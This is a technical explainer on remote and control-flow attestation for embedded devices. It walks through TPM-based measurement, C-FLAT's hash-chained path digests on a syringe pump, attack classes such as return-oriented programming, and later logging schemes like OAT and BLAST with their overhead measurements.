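# Control-flow and runtime-state attestation: proving how code executed, not only which code was loaded

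## What a code hash proves and what it leaves open

In remote attestation, one computer (the prover) gives another (the verifier) evidence about the software the prover is running. The verifier, usually at the far end of a network, uses this evidence to decide whether to trust the prover. In static attestation, the ordinary form, the evidence is a cryptographic hash of the prover's code. The hash is a fixed-size number, typically 20 to 48 bytes long, that changes if even one bit of the code changes. A network operator can use static attestation to keep infected laptops off the network, and a manufacturer can use it to withhold a valuable machine learning model from a device until the device has shown that it runs approved firmware.

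Control-flow attestation and related schemes give the verifier signed evidence of how the code executed: which path it took, which data it depended on, or whether a given function ran to completion. Researchers built them because an attacker can control a machine even when it holds the correct code.

Suppose a hospital's server attests a networked syringe pump, and an attacker sends the pump a message longer than its program expects. The program copies the message into a fixed-size area of memory, and the surplus bytes overwrite a return address, the stored location at which the processor resumes when a function ends. When the function ends, the processor resumes at a location the attacker chose within the pump's own code, and the pump delivers a dose that nobody ordered. If the server now asks for attestation, the pump hashes its code, signs the hash and replies on time. The signature is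 genuine and the hash is correct, since the attacker has not changed the code. *C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016), which introduced control-flow attestation and tried it on a real syringe pump program, starts from this failure, in which attestation succeeds although the device is no longer trustworthy.

### The challenge and the reply

*Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) describes a full version of the protocol, developed at IBM for Linux machines with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip with its own protected registers and keys. The following steps show why the server accepts the pump's answer.

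1. The verifier generates an unpredictable 160-bit number, called a nonce, and sends it to the prover as a challenge.
2. The prover's TPM signs the nonce together with the current value of a protected register, using a private key that only the chip can use.
3. The prover sends back this signature and a list with the hash of every program, library and kernel module it has loaded since it started.
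4. The verifier checks that a certificate ties the key to this particular machine, that the signature is valid, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the list reproduces the register's value. It then compares each hash on the list with a set of approved ones.

The certificate stops one machine from answering for another, and the nonce stops a compromised machine from replaying an answer it gave when it was healthy. The register protects the list. It starts at zero when the machine boots, and software can change it only through an operation called extend, which hashes the old value together with the new measurement *m*:

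register ← SHA1(register ‖ *m*)

The kernel extends the register with each new program's hash before running it, so a malicious program's hash is already in the register when it starts. The program can delete its entry from the list, but it cannot restore the register to match. A workstation at IBM accumulated no more than 500 entries and a typical web server about 250, so a verifier can realistically keep a table of approved values.

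The nonce proves that the TPM signed after the challenge arrived, but not when the code was measured. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, warns that the prover may have produced the signed values long before, for example at boot, and that its state may change immediately after it replies. Sailer and colleagues found that a verifier that attests a server before and after a transaction can miss a compromise in between if the server reboots into its old clean state before the second check. To close this gap, they proposed a counter that increases at each boot and never decreases.

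A counter doesn't help with the syringe pump, though. Sailer and colleagues list the reason among their assumptions: "We assume that code measurements are sufficient to describe its behavior." They knew this was a simplification, and observed that a web server's integrity also depends on the requests it receives from strangers. But they thought hashing those requests would be useless, because the verifier can't predict which values are harmless. The overlong message to the pump is this kind of input.

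### Roots of trust, enclaves and launch measurements

An attacker in full control of a prover could sign whatever hash the verifier expects if the signing key were within reach. Attestation therefore needs a root of trust, a small hardware or software component on the prover that is assumed to be uncompromised. *SoK* (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024), a systematic review of runtime defences, divides the root of trust's work into measuring the system, storing the secret key and signing the report. One component need not do all three. A TPM stores the key and signs the report, but it can't collect measurements itself, so another trusted component has to supply them.

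On many processors, the root of trust is in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents no outside software can alter, not even the operating system. Published designs use TEEs in two ways. With Arm's TrustZone, designers usually put the measuring code inside the TEE and leave the program being attested outside. With Intel's SGX, the program itself runs inside a protected region called an enclave, so its owner can use an untrusted operator's machine. Confidential virtual machines, such as those that AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX provide, extend the SGX arrangement to a whole guest operating system.

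Each of these platforms computes its hashes at a specific moment. In measured boot, each stage of start-up hashes the next before handing over control. Read-only code hashes the bootloader, and the bootloader hashes the kernel. *Measured Boot Design*, from the documentation of the open-source Arm firmware Trusted Firmware-A, also requires each stage to hash settings that affect security, such as debug configuration. Nothing measures the first stage, which is trusted because nobody can change it. Measured boot only keeps a record, while a separate mechanism, secure boot, halts the machine when a check fails.

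A confidential virtual machine gets its hash at launch. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) gives the rule in slightly simplified form: for each page of memory that the host loads into the new guest, the security processor replaces the running digest with Hash(digest ‖ page ‖ metadata). It later signs the result with a key derived from a chip-unique secret and the firmware version numbers. Intel's TDX has an equivalent register for the guest's initial contents, and the Linux kernel documentation (2025) also lists four "run-time extendable" registers. The guest can extend these with any 48-byte value, so their meaning depends entirely on what its software chooses to record.

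In practice, the guest records more hashes of loaded software. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts et al., 2026) reports that the most basic deployed form of attestation for confidential virtual machines covers mainly the hardware and firmware, and only the state at launch. Virtual TPMs and measured boot can extend the measurements to the kernel and selected applications. This helps a tenant who wants to know what the cloud provider started, but it only adds to the list of measured code, and the pump's list was already complete.

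### Four ways to subvert a running program

The pump's failure is one of several kinds, and telling them apart requires a way to describe what a program is supposed to do. A basic block is a run of instructions with one entry and one exit, which the processor always executes in full and in order. A control-flow graph (CFG) has the basic blocks as its nodes and the permitted jumps, calls and returns as its edges. An execution of the program is a walk along these edges. Here is a toy request handler for the pump, adapted from Abera and colleagues.

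```
A   set auth from the login; copy the request into buf; test auth
    if true, go to B; if false, go to C
B   move the plunger; go to D
C   record a refusal; go to D
D   send back the text at address reply; return to the main loop
```

The edges are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D and the return from D to the main loop. The handler has two legitimate paths, A→B→D for a logged-in user and A→C→D for anyone else. The bug is in block A, which copies the request into `buf` without checking its length. Suppose `auth`, `reply` and the handler's return address all lie beyond `buf` in memory. An attacker who has not logged in can then carry out any of four attacks by choosing the length and content of the message.

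| Attack | What the attacker changes | Path taken | Does a code hash reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | The return address, to point at new instructions placed in memory | A, C, D, then foreign code outside the CFG | Only if the new instructions lie in hashed memory when the prover computes the hash |
| Code reuse | The return address, to point at block B | A, C, D, B, although D→B is not an edge | No |
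| Corrupted decision variable | `auth`, from false to true | A, B, D, a valid path for the wrong user | No |
| Corrupted data on an unchanged path | `reply`, to point at a secret key | A, C, D, as for any refused request | No |

Code injection is the only one of these that a hash can catch, and it does so unreliably. If the attacker overwrites the pump's program memory, the next hash will differ. The hash will miss the new instructions if they sit in a data buffer, which it does not cover, or if the attacker erases them before the next measurement. Most systems instead deal with code injection through a rule, called W⊕X or data execution prevention, that memory may be writable or executable but never both at once.

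That rule pushed attackers towards code reuse, of which the jump to block B is the simplest case. In return-oriented programming, the attacker finds many short instruction sequences, called gadgets, that are already in the program and end in a return, and writes their addresses onto the stack. Each gadget does a small piece of work, and its return instruction then takes the next address from the stack and jumps there. With enough gadgets, the attacker can perform arbitrary computation without adding an instruction. Jump-oriented programming does the same with gadgets that end in indirect jumps or calls, whose destinations the program looks up while it runs, for instance through a function pointer. Abera and colleagues cite demonstrations of such attacks on Intel x86, SPARC, Arm and Atmel AVR processors, which range from server chips to tiny microcontrollers.

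Both return-oriented and jump-oriented programming make the processor take a transition that the CFG does not contain, so a truthful record of the path would expose them. Changing `auth` is harder to detect because every jump is legal. A verifier with a record of the path will notice the attack only if it also knows that this user should have been refused. Altering the `reply` pointer leaves the path the same as in an honest run, so even a perfect record of the path would not reveal the attack. Abera and colleagues put such attacks outside the scope of C-FLAT. These attacks can do just as much damage. *Control-Flow Attestation* (Sha, Shepherd and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 31 schemes, gives the example of a Linux program that launches other programs. An attacker who can influence the arguments of the launching call can run arbitrary commands without violating the CFG.

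The terms vary somewhat between authors. Attacks through `auth` and through `reply` are both data-only attacks, because neither modifies a code pointer. Ammar and colleagues subdivide data-only attacks by whether the attacker only alters a variable or chains many corruptions into a longer computation, which is called data-oriented programming. For attestation, it is more useful to classify attacks by whether they change the execution path, since that determines which evidence could reveal them.

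### What the schemes assume

Most work in the field shares one threat model. The attested program may contain memory bugs, and the attacker may exploit them through any input the program accepts. The attacker may also run malware anywhere on the prover outside the root of trust. Researchers also assume that the hardware works as specified, the root of trust has no exploitable flaws, the device enforces W⊕X, and nobody physically tampers with it. Sailer and colleagues, who targeted ordinary computers, also excluded attacks in which peripherals overwrite the kernel through direct memory access.

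Ammar and colleagues point out that a scheme can do without W⊕X if its root of trust hashes the code and prevents it from changing between hashing and execution. This matters for operating system kernels, which can typically switch W⊕X off, and for small microcontrollers, where all software runs at a single privilege level. *HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026), which attests enclaves, assumes that the attacker controls the entire host operating system. It excludes side channels, which leak secrets through timing and similar traces, and denial of service, which is trivial for anyone who controls the operating system.

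The assumption about the root of trust matters most, and it is harder to rely on with enclaves. *The Guard's Dilemma*, by Biondo, Conti and colleagues, recounts earlier research in which attackers exploited memory bugs inside SGX enclaves to extract secret keys and bypass remote attestation. Those attacks needed kernel privileges and crashed the enclave many times. SGX exists to protect programs from a hostile kernel, so the need for kernel privileges does little to reduce the threat. The processor itself may have worked as designed, because a bug in a program is enough to expose the attestation secrets when they share its enclave.

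Attempts to attest more than the loaded code began before C-FLAT, and so did the attacks on small devices that motivated it. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) used a return-oriented rootkit to defeat attestation on commodity sensors, and El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues (2012) sought a root of trust for low-end devices for which a security coprocessor was too expensive. C-FLAT continued this work with single-threaded programs on small microcontrollers, and most later schemes stayed with embedded hardware, some of it running at 1 to 16 MHz. Many of these schemes' limits come from that setting, where a program is typically one statically linked module, small enough for the verifier to analyse in full.

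## Measuring an execution path with a hash chain

C-FLAT builds its evidence much as a TPM builds its register, but it hashes the steps of an execution instead of the programs a machine has loaded. At every branch, call or return in the attested program, trusted code on the prover updates a running value:

`H_i = H(H_prev, N_i)`

Here H is the cryptographic hash function BLAKE2, N_i identifies the basic block the program has just executed, and H_prev is the previous value, or 0 at the start. The final value is a path digest, a fixed-size number that depends on which blocks ran and in what order. C-FLAT identifies a block by its entry and exit addresses, so a jump into the middle of a legitimate block also changes the digest. Abera and colleagues considered sending the verifier a plain list of branches instead, but rejected the idea because programs branch so often that the list would be too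 long for a small device to store and slow for the verifier to process.

The verifier does much of its work in advance. It extracts the CFG of the program, or of the one function it cares about, computes the digest of each legitimate path and stores the results in a measurement database. To attest the prover, it sends a challenge *c* containing the name of the code to run and a fresh nonce. The prover runs the code while a trusted component, the measurement engine, accumulates the evidence, *Auth*. At the end, the engine signs the evidence and the challenge with a key *K* that only it knows:

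`r = Sig_K(Auth, c)`

The verifier checks the signature and looks up *Auth* in its database. It also relies on static attestation, because a correct sequence of blocks doesn't show that the intended code ran if an attacker has rewritten the blocks' contents.

The weak point is filling the database of legitimate digests. Abera and colleagues describe the CFG analysis as static, but their prototype obtained them by running the program on a set of inputs and recording the results. A legitimate path that none of those inputs exercised would look like an attack. *OAT* (2018), which proposes a successor to C-FLAT, argues that nobody can compute all the legitimate digests of an ordinary program in advance. Abera and colleagues concede that exploring every path of a general program is an open problem, which is one reason they kept to small embedded programs.

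### Three executions worked by hand

A pump moves its plunger by turning a motor through many small steps. A more realistic version of the pump's request handler therefore has a loop where block B used to be:

```
A   read the login and the request; if auth is true, go to B; if false, go to C
B   if motor steps remain, go to E; otherwise go to D
E   turn the motor one step; go back to B
C   record a refusal; go to D
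D   send the reply; return to the main loop
```

BLAKE2 is too laborious to compute by hand, but a toy function shows how the chain works. Blocks A to E have the numbers 1 to 5, and the chain starts at 0. At each block, the function multiplies the previous value by 10, adds the block's number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. A refused request passes through A, C and D. Block A gives 1, C gives 13, and D gives 134, which leaves a remainder of 37.

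| Execution | Blocks in order | Running value |
|---|---|---|
| Refused request | A, C, D | 1, 13, 37 |
| Accepted request, one motor step | A, B, E, B, D | 1, 12, 28, 88, 11 |
| Refused request, then a hijacked return to B | A, C, D, B, E, B, D | 1, 13, 37, 81, 39, 4, 44 |

The verifier's database contains 37 and 11. In the last row, the attacker overwrote the return address so that D leads to B, and placed a second address on the stack so that the handler eventually returns to the main loop. The chain ends at 44, which is not in the database. An attacker could easily find a few extra blocks that bring the toy function's value back to 11, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with BLAKE2.

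An attacker who changes `auth` from false to true produces 11, a valid digest, so the database alone can't expose the attack. Even when the digest is invalid, *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024) points out that the verifier has only that final digest and the program binary, so it can't directly tell where the execution went wrong.

### Loops

The plain chain's final value changes with the dose. Two motor steps take the handler through A, B, E, B, E, B and D, and the toy value comes out as 60 instead of 11. Each dose therefore needs its own entry in the database. That would be manageable for one simple loop, but the entries multiply when a program has several. An if-else inside the loop adds even more, because each iteration can then take either of two routes. Twenty iterations allow more than a million different sequences, all of them legitimate.

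C-FLAT deals with this by treating a loop as a program of its own. When the handler goes from A to B, the engine sets aside the current value, 1, and starts a new chain from 0. Block B gives 2 and E gives 25. Back at B, the engine notes that it has seen loop path 25 once and starts again from 0. The next iteration also gives 25, so the engine only has to raise the count. When the loop ends, the engine returns to the saved value and continues as though the handler had passed through B once, which gives 12 at B and 27 at D. For a dose of *n* steps, the evidence is:

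`Auth = 27, <1, {<25, n>}>`

The final digest is now 27 for every dose, so one database entry covers them all. The number 25 stands for the route through the loop, and *n* is the number of times the program took it. The 1 is the value the engine set aside on entry. The verifier uses it to determine at what stage the loop ran, which matters if a program enters the same loop from two places. The hijacked execution still differs, with a final digest of 38 and a loop record that begins with 37.

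*Auth* no longer has a fixed size. It grows with the number of distinct paths the program takes through its loops, but not with the number of iterations, except for the extra digits needed to record a larger count.

As a result, the verifier can no longer see the order of the iterations. Suppose the loop had two routes, one that turns the motor and one that waits. A report of 100 turns and 100 waits would fit both a slow, even infusion and 100 quick turns followed by a long pause, which could affect a patient quite differently. A plain chain would have given these two executions different digests.

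The same mechanism handles nested loops. Each inner loop gets its own chain and records, and so does each recursive call. A function that contains a loop and calls itself can have several copies of that loop in progress at once, so the engine matches each return to its call to keep their counts separate.

A `break` statement needs special treatment because it leaves a loop without going back through the test at the top. Suppose the handler checks for a blocked tube at every motor step and, if it finds one, jumps to a new block F (number 6), which stops the motor and breaks out to D. C-FLAT takes the saved value of 1, then hashes B to mark the loop, F to mark the exit, and finally D. In the toy example, these three hashes give 12, 29 and 3. The verifier can tell from a final digest of 3 instead of 27 that the pump cut the dose short. Abera and colleagues apply the same rule to `goto` statements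 that jump out of several loops at once.

### Matching returns to calls

A function called from more than one place poses a different problem. Suppose the accepting and refusing branches of the handler both call a function that writes to the pump's log. The CFG has two return edges from the log function, one for each branch. An attacker whose request the pump has refused could overwrite the log function's return address so that the function returns to the accepting branch, and every edge on that path would be in the CFG.

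C-FLAT's analysis gives each call edge the same index as its corresponding return edge, and the verifier accepts only digests of paths on which these indices match. The hash chain includes the block that made the call, so a path that returns to the wrong call site produces a different digest, which the verifier will not find in the database.

Indirect calls make this harder because static analysis may be unable to determine where they lead. Abera and colleagues suggest either running the program and recording the destinations, or allowing every return to land after any indirect call whose destination remains unknown. The second option would let some hijacked returns pass as legitimate. The researchers argue that embedded programs are usually simple enough for precise analysis, and report that basic dynamic analysis quickly found the valid paths of their own test program.

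### Intercepting every branch

The C-FLAT prototype runs on a Raspberry Pi 2, a single-board computer with an Arm processor. As is usual with TrustZone, the measurement engine runs inside the TEE, called the secure world, and the attested program runs outside it, in the normal world. The program runs directly on the hardware, without an operating system.

Before deployment, a rewriting tool replaces every control-flow instruction in the program's binary with a jump to a trampoline, a short routine that carries out the original instruction and reports it.

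1. The trampoline works out where the original instruction would have gone. It finds the destination of a direct branch in a read-only table, that of an indirect branch in a register, and that of a return in a register or on the stack.
2. It switches the processor into the secure world and passes on the addresses where the jump starts and ends.
3. The engine updates the hash chain or the loop records.
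4. The processor switches back, and the program continues at the destination.

The trampolines are in the normal world, where the attacker can reach them. Static attestation shows that they were intact when the program was loaded, and W⊕X stops the attacker from rewriting them afterwards. A return-oriented attack can't bypass them, because the tool has rewritten every return. On x86 processors, an attacker could jump into the middle of an instruction and make the processor read the remaining bytes as a different instruction that the tool would not have rewritten. The 32-bit Arm instruction set prevents this by requiring every instruction to start at an aligned address. The engine can also check that a trampoline is about to go to the destination it reported.

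C-FLAT can rewrite a program without its source code, and Abera and colleagues present the whole technique as not needing it. However, the trampolines need exclusive use of the register in which Arm processors keep return addresses, and some programs also use that register for ordinary data. The paper suggests a compiler option as a remedy, but this helps only someone who can recompile the program.

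### Attacks on a syringe pump

For their main test, Abera and colleagues ported the software of Open Syringe Pump, an open-source design built around an Arduino microcontroller, to the Raspberry Pi. They changed less than a quarter of the source code and left the CFG as it was. The compiled program has 13,000 instructions, and its CFG has 332 edges, 20 of which are loops. The program's two kinds of command set the quantity of fluid and move the syringe to dispense or withdraw it.

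They attested only the code that runs immediately after an outside input, reasoning that the pump's state doesn't change at other times. Yadav (2026), in *Whole-Program and Non-Bare-Metal Control-Flow Attestation*, objects that this kind of partial attestation misses attacks on the code it leaves out.

The evidence, *Auth*, was compact, taking up at most 1,527 bytes for setting the quantity, which involved 16 loop invocations and 18 distinct loop paths, and at most 1,179 bytes for moving the syringe. Each command's final digest was the same for every quantity, so the dose showed up only in the loop counts, which are quite sensitive to it. When Yadav ran the same ported program, the relevant loop ran 68 times for 10 microlitres and 75 times for 11.

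Abera and colleagues then wrote three exploits against the code that moves the syringe:

- The first used a memory error that they had planted themselves. A chain of gadgets loaded an argument into a register and jumped to the function that moves the syringe, so the pump dispensed fluid that nobody had requested. C-FLAT reported a digest that was not in the database.
- The second corrupted the variable that holds the quantity. The path was legitimate, but the loop count revealed how much fluid the pump had dispensed.
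- The third altered the table that the program uses to translate signals from the keypad into keys, which made it believe that someone had pressed a key. The program searches this table in a loop, and the number of iterations showed which key it thought it had found.

C-FLAT recorded all three attacks, but the verifier needs different information to catch each one. A database is enough for the gadget chain. To catch the wrong dose, the verifier must know the right one, which it does if it sent the order itself. To catch the phantom key press, it must know that nobody touched the keypad. Abera and colleagues assume the verifier knows this and don't explain how a remote server would find out.

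C-FLAT could miss an attack on programs that legitimately change the permissions on their own code memory. An attacker could corrupt the arguments of that operation and overwrite a block of code without changing the execution path. C-FLAT would detect this only if the new code made unexpected calls into the old code.

### What the measurements cost

C-FLAT adds time in proportion to the number of control-flow events. When the pump set a quantity, the measurement algorithm in the secure world accounted for 79.8 per cent of the added time, switching between worlds for 11.9 per cent and the trampolines for 8.3 per cent. When the pump moved the syringe, the shares were 72.3, 17.5 and 10.2 per cent. Eliminating the switching time on this board would therefore have reduced the overhead by less than a fifth.

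Attestation added 1.2 seconds to a dose of 0.5 ml, 2.4 seconds to 1 ml and 4.8 seconds to 2 ml. Yadav infers from the published timings that each visit to the secure world took about 40 microseconds. At that rate, the 0.5 ml dose would involve about 30,000 events.

Abera and colleagues put the "real-world" overhead at between 0.03 and 0.13 per cent. They assume typical flow rates of 0.5, 1 and 2 ml per hour, so that each dose takes an hour to deliver. An overhead of 1.2 seconds is 0.03 per cent of that hour, and 4.8 seconds is 0.13 per cent. The result therefore depends on the infusion schedule as much as on C-FLAT. Delivering the same dose at half the speed would halve the percentage without any change to the software.

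Overhead is more usually measured against the program's own running time, and Yadav supplies that missing baseline. Without instrumentation, the ported pump program took 1.28 seconds for 0.5 ml, 2.56 seconds for 1 ml and 5.12 seconds for 2 ml. The time C-FLAT added is about 94 per cent of these figures. The ratio is approximate because Yadav used a Raspberry Pi 3, a later model than the one C-FLAT ran on. Still, attestation seems to have nearly doubled the program's running time, which is far more than an overhead of 0.13 per cent.

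A pump that spreads half a millilitre over an hour has plenty of idle time, so one extra second of computing is unlikely to matter. But the small figures are no basis for judging a program that keeps its processor busy, or a pump that has to deliver the whole dose at once. Attestation also stretches any delay that a program creates by running a loop a fixed number of times. Abera and colleagues recommend using the system timer instead, or shortening the delay loops to compensate.

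The verifier can also request attestation less often. When the pump is not under attestation, the overhead falls by 72 to 80 per cent, roughly the measurement algorithm's share of the total. About 0.3 seconds of the original 1.2 seconds of overhead remains.

A second trial used the temperature controller of a soldering iron, a much larger program with 70,000 instructions and 1,020 CFG edges, 40 of them loops. Abera and colleagues attested only its critical section, which reads the temperature, compares it with the desired one and adjusts the output. C-FLAT added an average of 237 microseconds to each iteration over 100 runs, and *Auth* was at most 490 bytes long. The researchers confirmed that the digests were correct but report no attacks on the controller. The trial shows that C-FLAT can attest a small part of a larger program. It is weak evidence that the method would cope with a larger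 attested part, because *Auth* was less than a third as long as in the pump trial.

*C-FLAT* again uses elapsed time as the baseline for the controller's overhead, which it gives as 0.03 per cent. That figure assumes one attestation per second, which comes to 0.024 per cent by the paper's own measurement. A year later, however, *LO-FAT* (Dessouky, Zeitouni and colleagues, 2017), which shares five of *C-FLAT*'s eight authors, lists "high performance overhead" among *C-FLAT*'s practical limitations and moves the hash chain into hardware that runs alongside the processor.

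## Path explosion and the move from digests to logs

C-FLAT's database needs a digest for every legitimate path, and each additional branch can double the number of paths. A program that makes 40 two-way decisions in a row, with both outcomes legitimate each time, has 2^40 paths, or about 1.1 trillion. With 32-byte digests, the database would take up about 35 terabytes, and ten more decisions would increase that to 36 petabytes. A log of which way each of the 40 decisions went would take up only 40 bits, or five bytes, compared with 32 bytes for a single digest.

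Loops make path explosion worse. A loop with two routes through its body that runs 100 times can execute in 2^100 ways, or about 10^30. With C-FLAT's loop counters, the database needs only the two loop digests and one final digest, and the evidence contains two counts that add up to 100. But there are only 101 such pairs of counts, because they don't record the order of the iterations. If each route ran 50 times, the iterations could have come in about 10^29 different orders. A 100-bit log, with one bit per iteration for the route taken, would distinguish all 2^100 executions.

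The counters also don't reduce the number of paths created by branches within an iteration. If the 40 decisions sit inside the loop body, each iteration can take any of 2^40 routes, and the verifier again needs 35 terabytes of digests. *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (Tyler, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) gives this path explosion as one reason why later schemes mostly record the path itself. The other reason is that a digest can't show the verifier what an attacker did. With a log, the difficulty moves to the prover, which has to record, protect and send evidence that grows for as long as the program runs.

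### One bit per branch

*OAT* keeps the log short by leaving out whatever the verifier can work out from the CFG. A programmer marks the start and end of an operation, a self-contained task such as giving an injection, and the device records control flow only between the two marks. Operations can't contain one another. Within an operation, the compiler inserts code that reports three kinds of event to a measurement engine in the TEE:

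- For a conditional branch, the engine appends one bit to a trace: 1 if the program took the branch and 0 if it didn't.
- For an indirect call or jump, it appends the destination address.
- For a return, it updates a running hash, H ← Hash(H ‖ return address), and appends nothing.

Direct jumps and calls need no evidence because each has only one possible destination.

The verifier starts at the operation's first block and follows the CFG. Where more than one block could come next, the next item in the trace shows which one the device took, so the verifier doesn't have to search. It keeps its own call stack to work out where each return should go, and hashes these expected addresses the same way the device hashed the actual ones. If an attacker has redirected a return, the two hashes will differ. Hashing the returns doesn't bring back path explosion, because the verifier is following a single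 path and computes only one hash.

During a syringe pump's injection, the device recorded 488 conditional branches, one indirect call and 1,946 returns. The trace was 69 bytes long, with 61 bytes for the branches and 8 for the call's address. Logging the returns as well would have made it 42,941 bytes. Across five embedded programs, hashing returns instead of logging them shortened the trace by an average of 97 per cent. Indirect calls take up the most space per entry in the remaining trace. In a remote movement controller, 100 of them made up 800 of the trace's 913 bytes.

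Attestation slowed the five operations by an average of 2.7 per cent, ranging from 1.3 to 4.5 per cent. The slowdown was small because the programs rarely reported events. Each report required a switch into the TEE and back, which took 0.045 milliseconds, and starting and ending an attestation took another 64 milliseconds. For the pump's roughly 2,400 events, that comes to about 0.17 seconds, close to the 0.19 seconds that attestation added. The pump reported about 240 events per second during its ten-second injection, whereas a program that keeps its processor busy can produce tens of millions per second.

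### Counting switches in whole programs

Yadav measured how many switches C-FLAT and OAT would need to attest entire programs from Embench-IoT, a benchmark suite that represents the work of connected embedded devices. Yadav treated each whole program as a single OAT operation. The table shows five of the 15 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Normal running time | TEE switches with C-FLAT | TEE switches with OAT |
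|---|---|---|---|
| cubic | 1.8 s | 2.0 million | 0.9 million |
| tarfind | 3.8 s | 268 million | 117 million |
| nettle-sha256 | 12.0 s | 223 million | 34 million |
| crc32 | 11.6 s | 872 million | 349 million |
| primecount | 15.3 s | 1,607 million | 880 million |

A switch took 190 microseconds on Yadav's Raspberry Pi 3. At that rate, C-FLAT would need about 85 hours to attest primecount, which normally finishes in 15 seconds. Yadav estimates from the counts and the switching time that earlier methods slow whole programs by 100 to 1,000 times. The same figures imply a wider range for C-FLAT, from about 220 times for cubic to 20,000 times for primecount.

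Attesting only a random sample of function calls reduces the number of switches. Yadav tested this by compiling two copies of each function, one with code to report its path and one without. Random bits from the verifier determined which copy each call ran. With 1 per cent of calls attested, crc32 still made 7 million switches and took 1,396 seconds. That is about 200 microseconds of added time per switch, which supports the estimates for full attestation.

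With one call in 100,000 recorded, 13 of the 17 programs in this test slowed by less than 30 per cent. But crc32 still took nearly twice as long as normal, probably because it had to consult the bit string before each of its 174 million calls. At that rate, an attack confined to one call would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in the evidence. The bit string is also in the program's own memory. Changing it would show up in the evidence, but an attacker who could read it might wait for an unrecorded call. Yadav concluded that sampling gives up too much security and still adds too much overhead.

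### BLAST: numbering whole paths

Yadav's alternative, BLAST, attests every call but enters the TEE far less often, because the program writes its evidence to a log in ordinary memory and the TEE collects it in large batches. BLAST also reduces the number of log entries with Ball-Larus numbering, a technique programmers have long used to find which paths through their code run most often. It gives each path through a function its own number, which the program calculates as it runs.

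Take the pump's request handler without the motor loop, and add a battery check at the end:

```
A   test auth; if true, go to B; if false, go to C
B   move the plunger; go to D
C   record a refusal; go to D
D   send the reply; if the battery is low, go to G; otherwise go to H
G   sound an alarm; go to H
H   return to the main loop
```

The algorithm works backwards, counting the routes from each block to the end. H and G have one each. D has two, one directly to H and one through G. B and C also have two each, since both lead to D, and A has four. The algorithm then assigns a value to every edge. The first edge out of a block gets 0, and each further edge gets the number of routes that the earlier edges cover. D→H gets 0 and D→G gets 1. A→B gets 0, and A→C gets 2 because two routes go through B. Every other edge is the only one out of its block and gets 0.

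| Path | Sum of edge values |
|---|---|
| A, B, D, H | 0 |
| A, B, D, G, H | 1 |
| A, C, D, H | 2 |
| A, C, D, G, H | 3 |

The program keeps the sum in a register. It adds 2 when it refuses a request and 1 when the battery is low, and writes the sum to the log once, when the handler returns. The verifier can recover the path from the sum. If the sum is 3, it starts at A and takes the edge with the largest value no greater than 3, which is A→C with a value of 2. That leaves 1, so at D it takes the edge to G.

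The algorithm numbers a function's *N* loop-free paths from 0 to *N* − 1. It can also move the additions to edges that the program seldom takes while still giving each path a unique number. The numbers carry about as much information as OAT's branch bits, but the program makes one log entry per path instead of one per branch. BLAST's prototype stores each number in 32 bits, which would be too few for the earlier example's 40 successive branches if they were all in one function.

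A loop would make the number of paths unlimited, so BLAST cuts the path at the end of each iteration. It writes the current path number to the log and resets the register to a value that keeps the numbers for later iterations distinct. Before a function call, it logs the caller's path number so far and the identity of the called function, which then starts its own count.

### Protecting and compressing the log

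A log in the program's own memory is within reach of the attacker that it is meant to expose. BLAST defends it in several steps:

1. The compiler reserves two processor registers, one for the path number and one for the next free position in the log. No other code in the program uses them. On the benchmarks, giving up these registers cost less than 0.25 per cent in running time.
2. After every ordinary instruction that writes to memory, the compiler inserts a check that stops the program if the write landed in the log. This technique is called software fault isolation. Designers usually place such checks before the write, but an attacker could then jump past the check and straight to the write.
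3. The log has two halves of 512 kilobytes, each followed by a write-protected page. When the program fills one half and runs into that page, the hardware raises a fault and the TEE adds the contents of that half to a running hash. Meanwhile, the program continues in the other half.

Primecount's log was 1,077 megabytes. Collecting it half a megabyte at a time requires entering the TEE about 2,150 times, compared with C-FLAT's 1.6 billion switches. These protections assume that the program runs without an operating system or on one that the verifier trusts.

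The prover normally sends only the signed hash. If the verifier doesn't recognise it, the prover sends the log as well, compressed into a grammar. Each distinct pair of function and path number becomes a symbol, and the compressor replaces any sequence that recurs with a rule. The log *abcdbc*, for example, becomes:

```
S → a X d X
X → b c
```

Rules can refer to other rules, so a grammar can describe a thousand identical iterations with about ten rules, each doubling the one before. The verifier expands the grammar to recover the log, then hashes the log and checks that the result matches the signed value. Unlike C-FLAT's counters, this compression preserves the order of events.

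| Benchmark | Overhead without inlining | Overhead with inlining | Raw log | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cubic | 15% | 14% | 1.2 MB | 216 bytes |
| tarfind | 518% | 83% | 185 MB | 257,756 bytes |
| nettle-sha256 | 9% | 9% | 132 MB | 336 bytes |
| crc32 | 808% | 58% | 665 MB | 147 bytes |
| primecount | 85% | 85% | 1,077 MB | 73,478 bytes |

Inlining, in which the compiler copies small functions into the code that calls them, removes the log entries for those calls. It greatly sped up crc32 and tarfind but slowed some other benchmarks. The main result in Yadav's thesis, an average overhead of 67 per cent, uses the faster version of each program, with or without inlining. The average was 70 per cent with inlining everywhere and 185 per cent without it. All these figures assume a spare processor core to hash one half of the log while the program fills the other. On a single core, the average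 rose to 175 per cent.

Most of the improvement over earlier methods comes from keeping the log in ordinary memory. When Yadav gave C-FLAT and OAT the same kind of log, C-FLAT took 162 seconds on primecount instead of an estimated 85 hours, and Ball-Larus numbering reduced this to 28 seconds. On average across the benchmarks, the modified C-FLAT took 3.3 times as long as BLAST, and the modified OAT took 1.7 times as long. On the syringe pump program, BLAST added 0.14 seconds to a 0.5 ml dose, compared with 1.2 seconds for C-FLAT, and covered the whole program with a single TEE switch.

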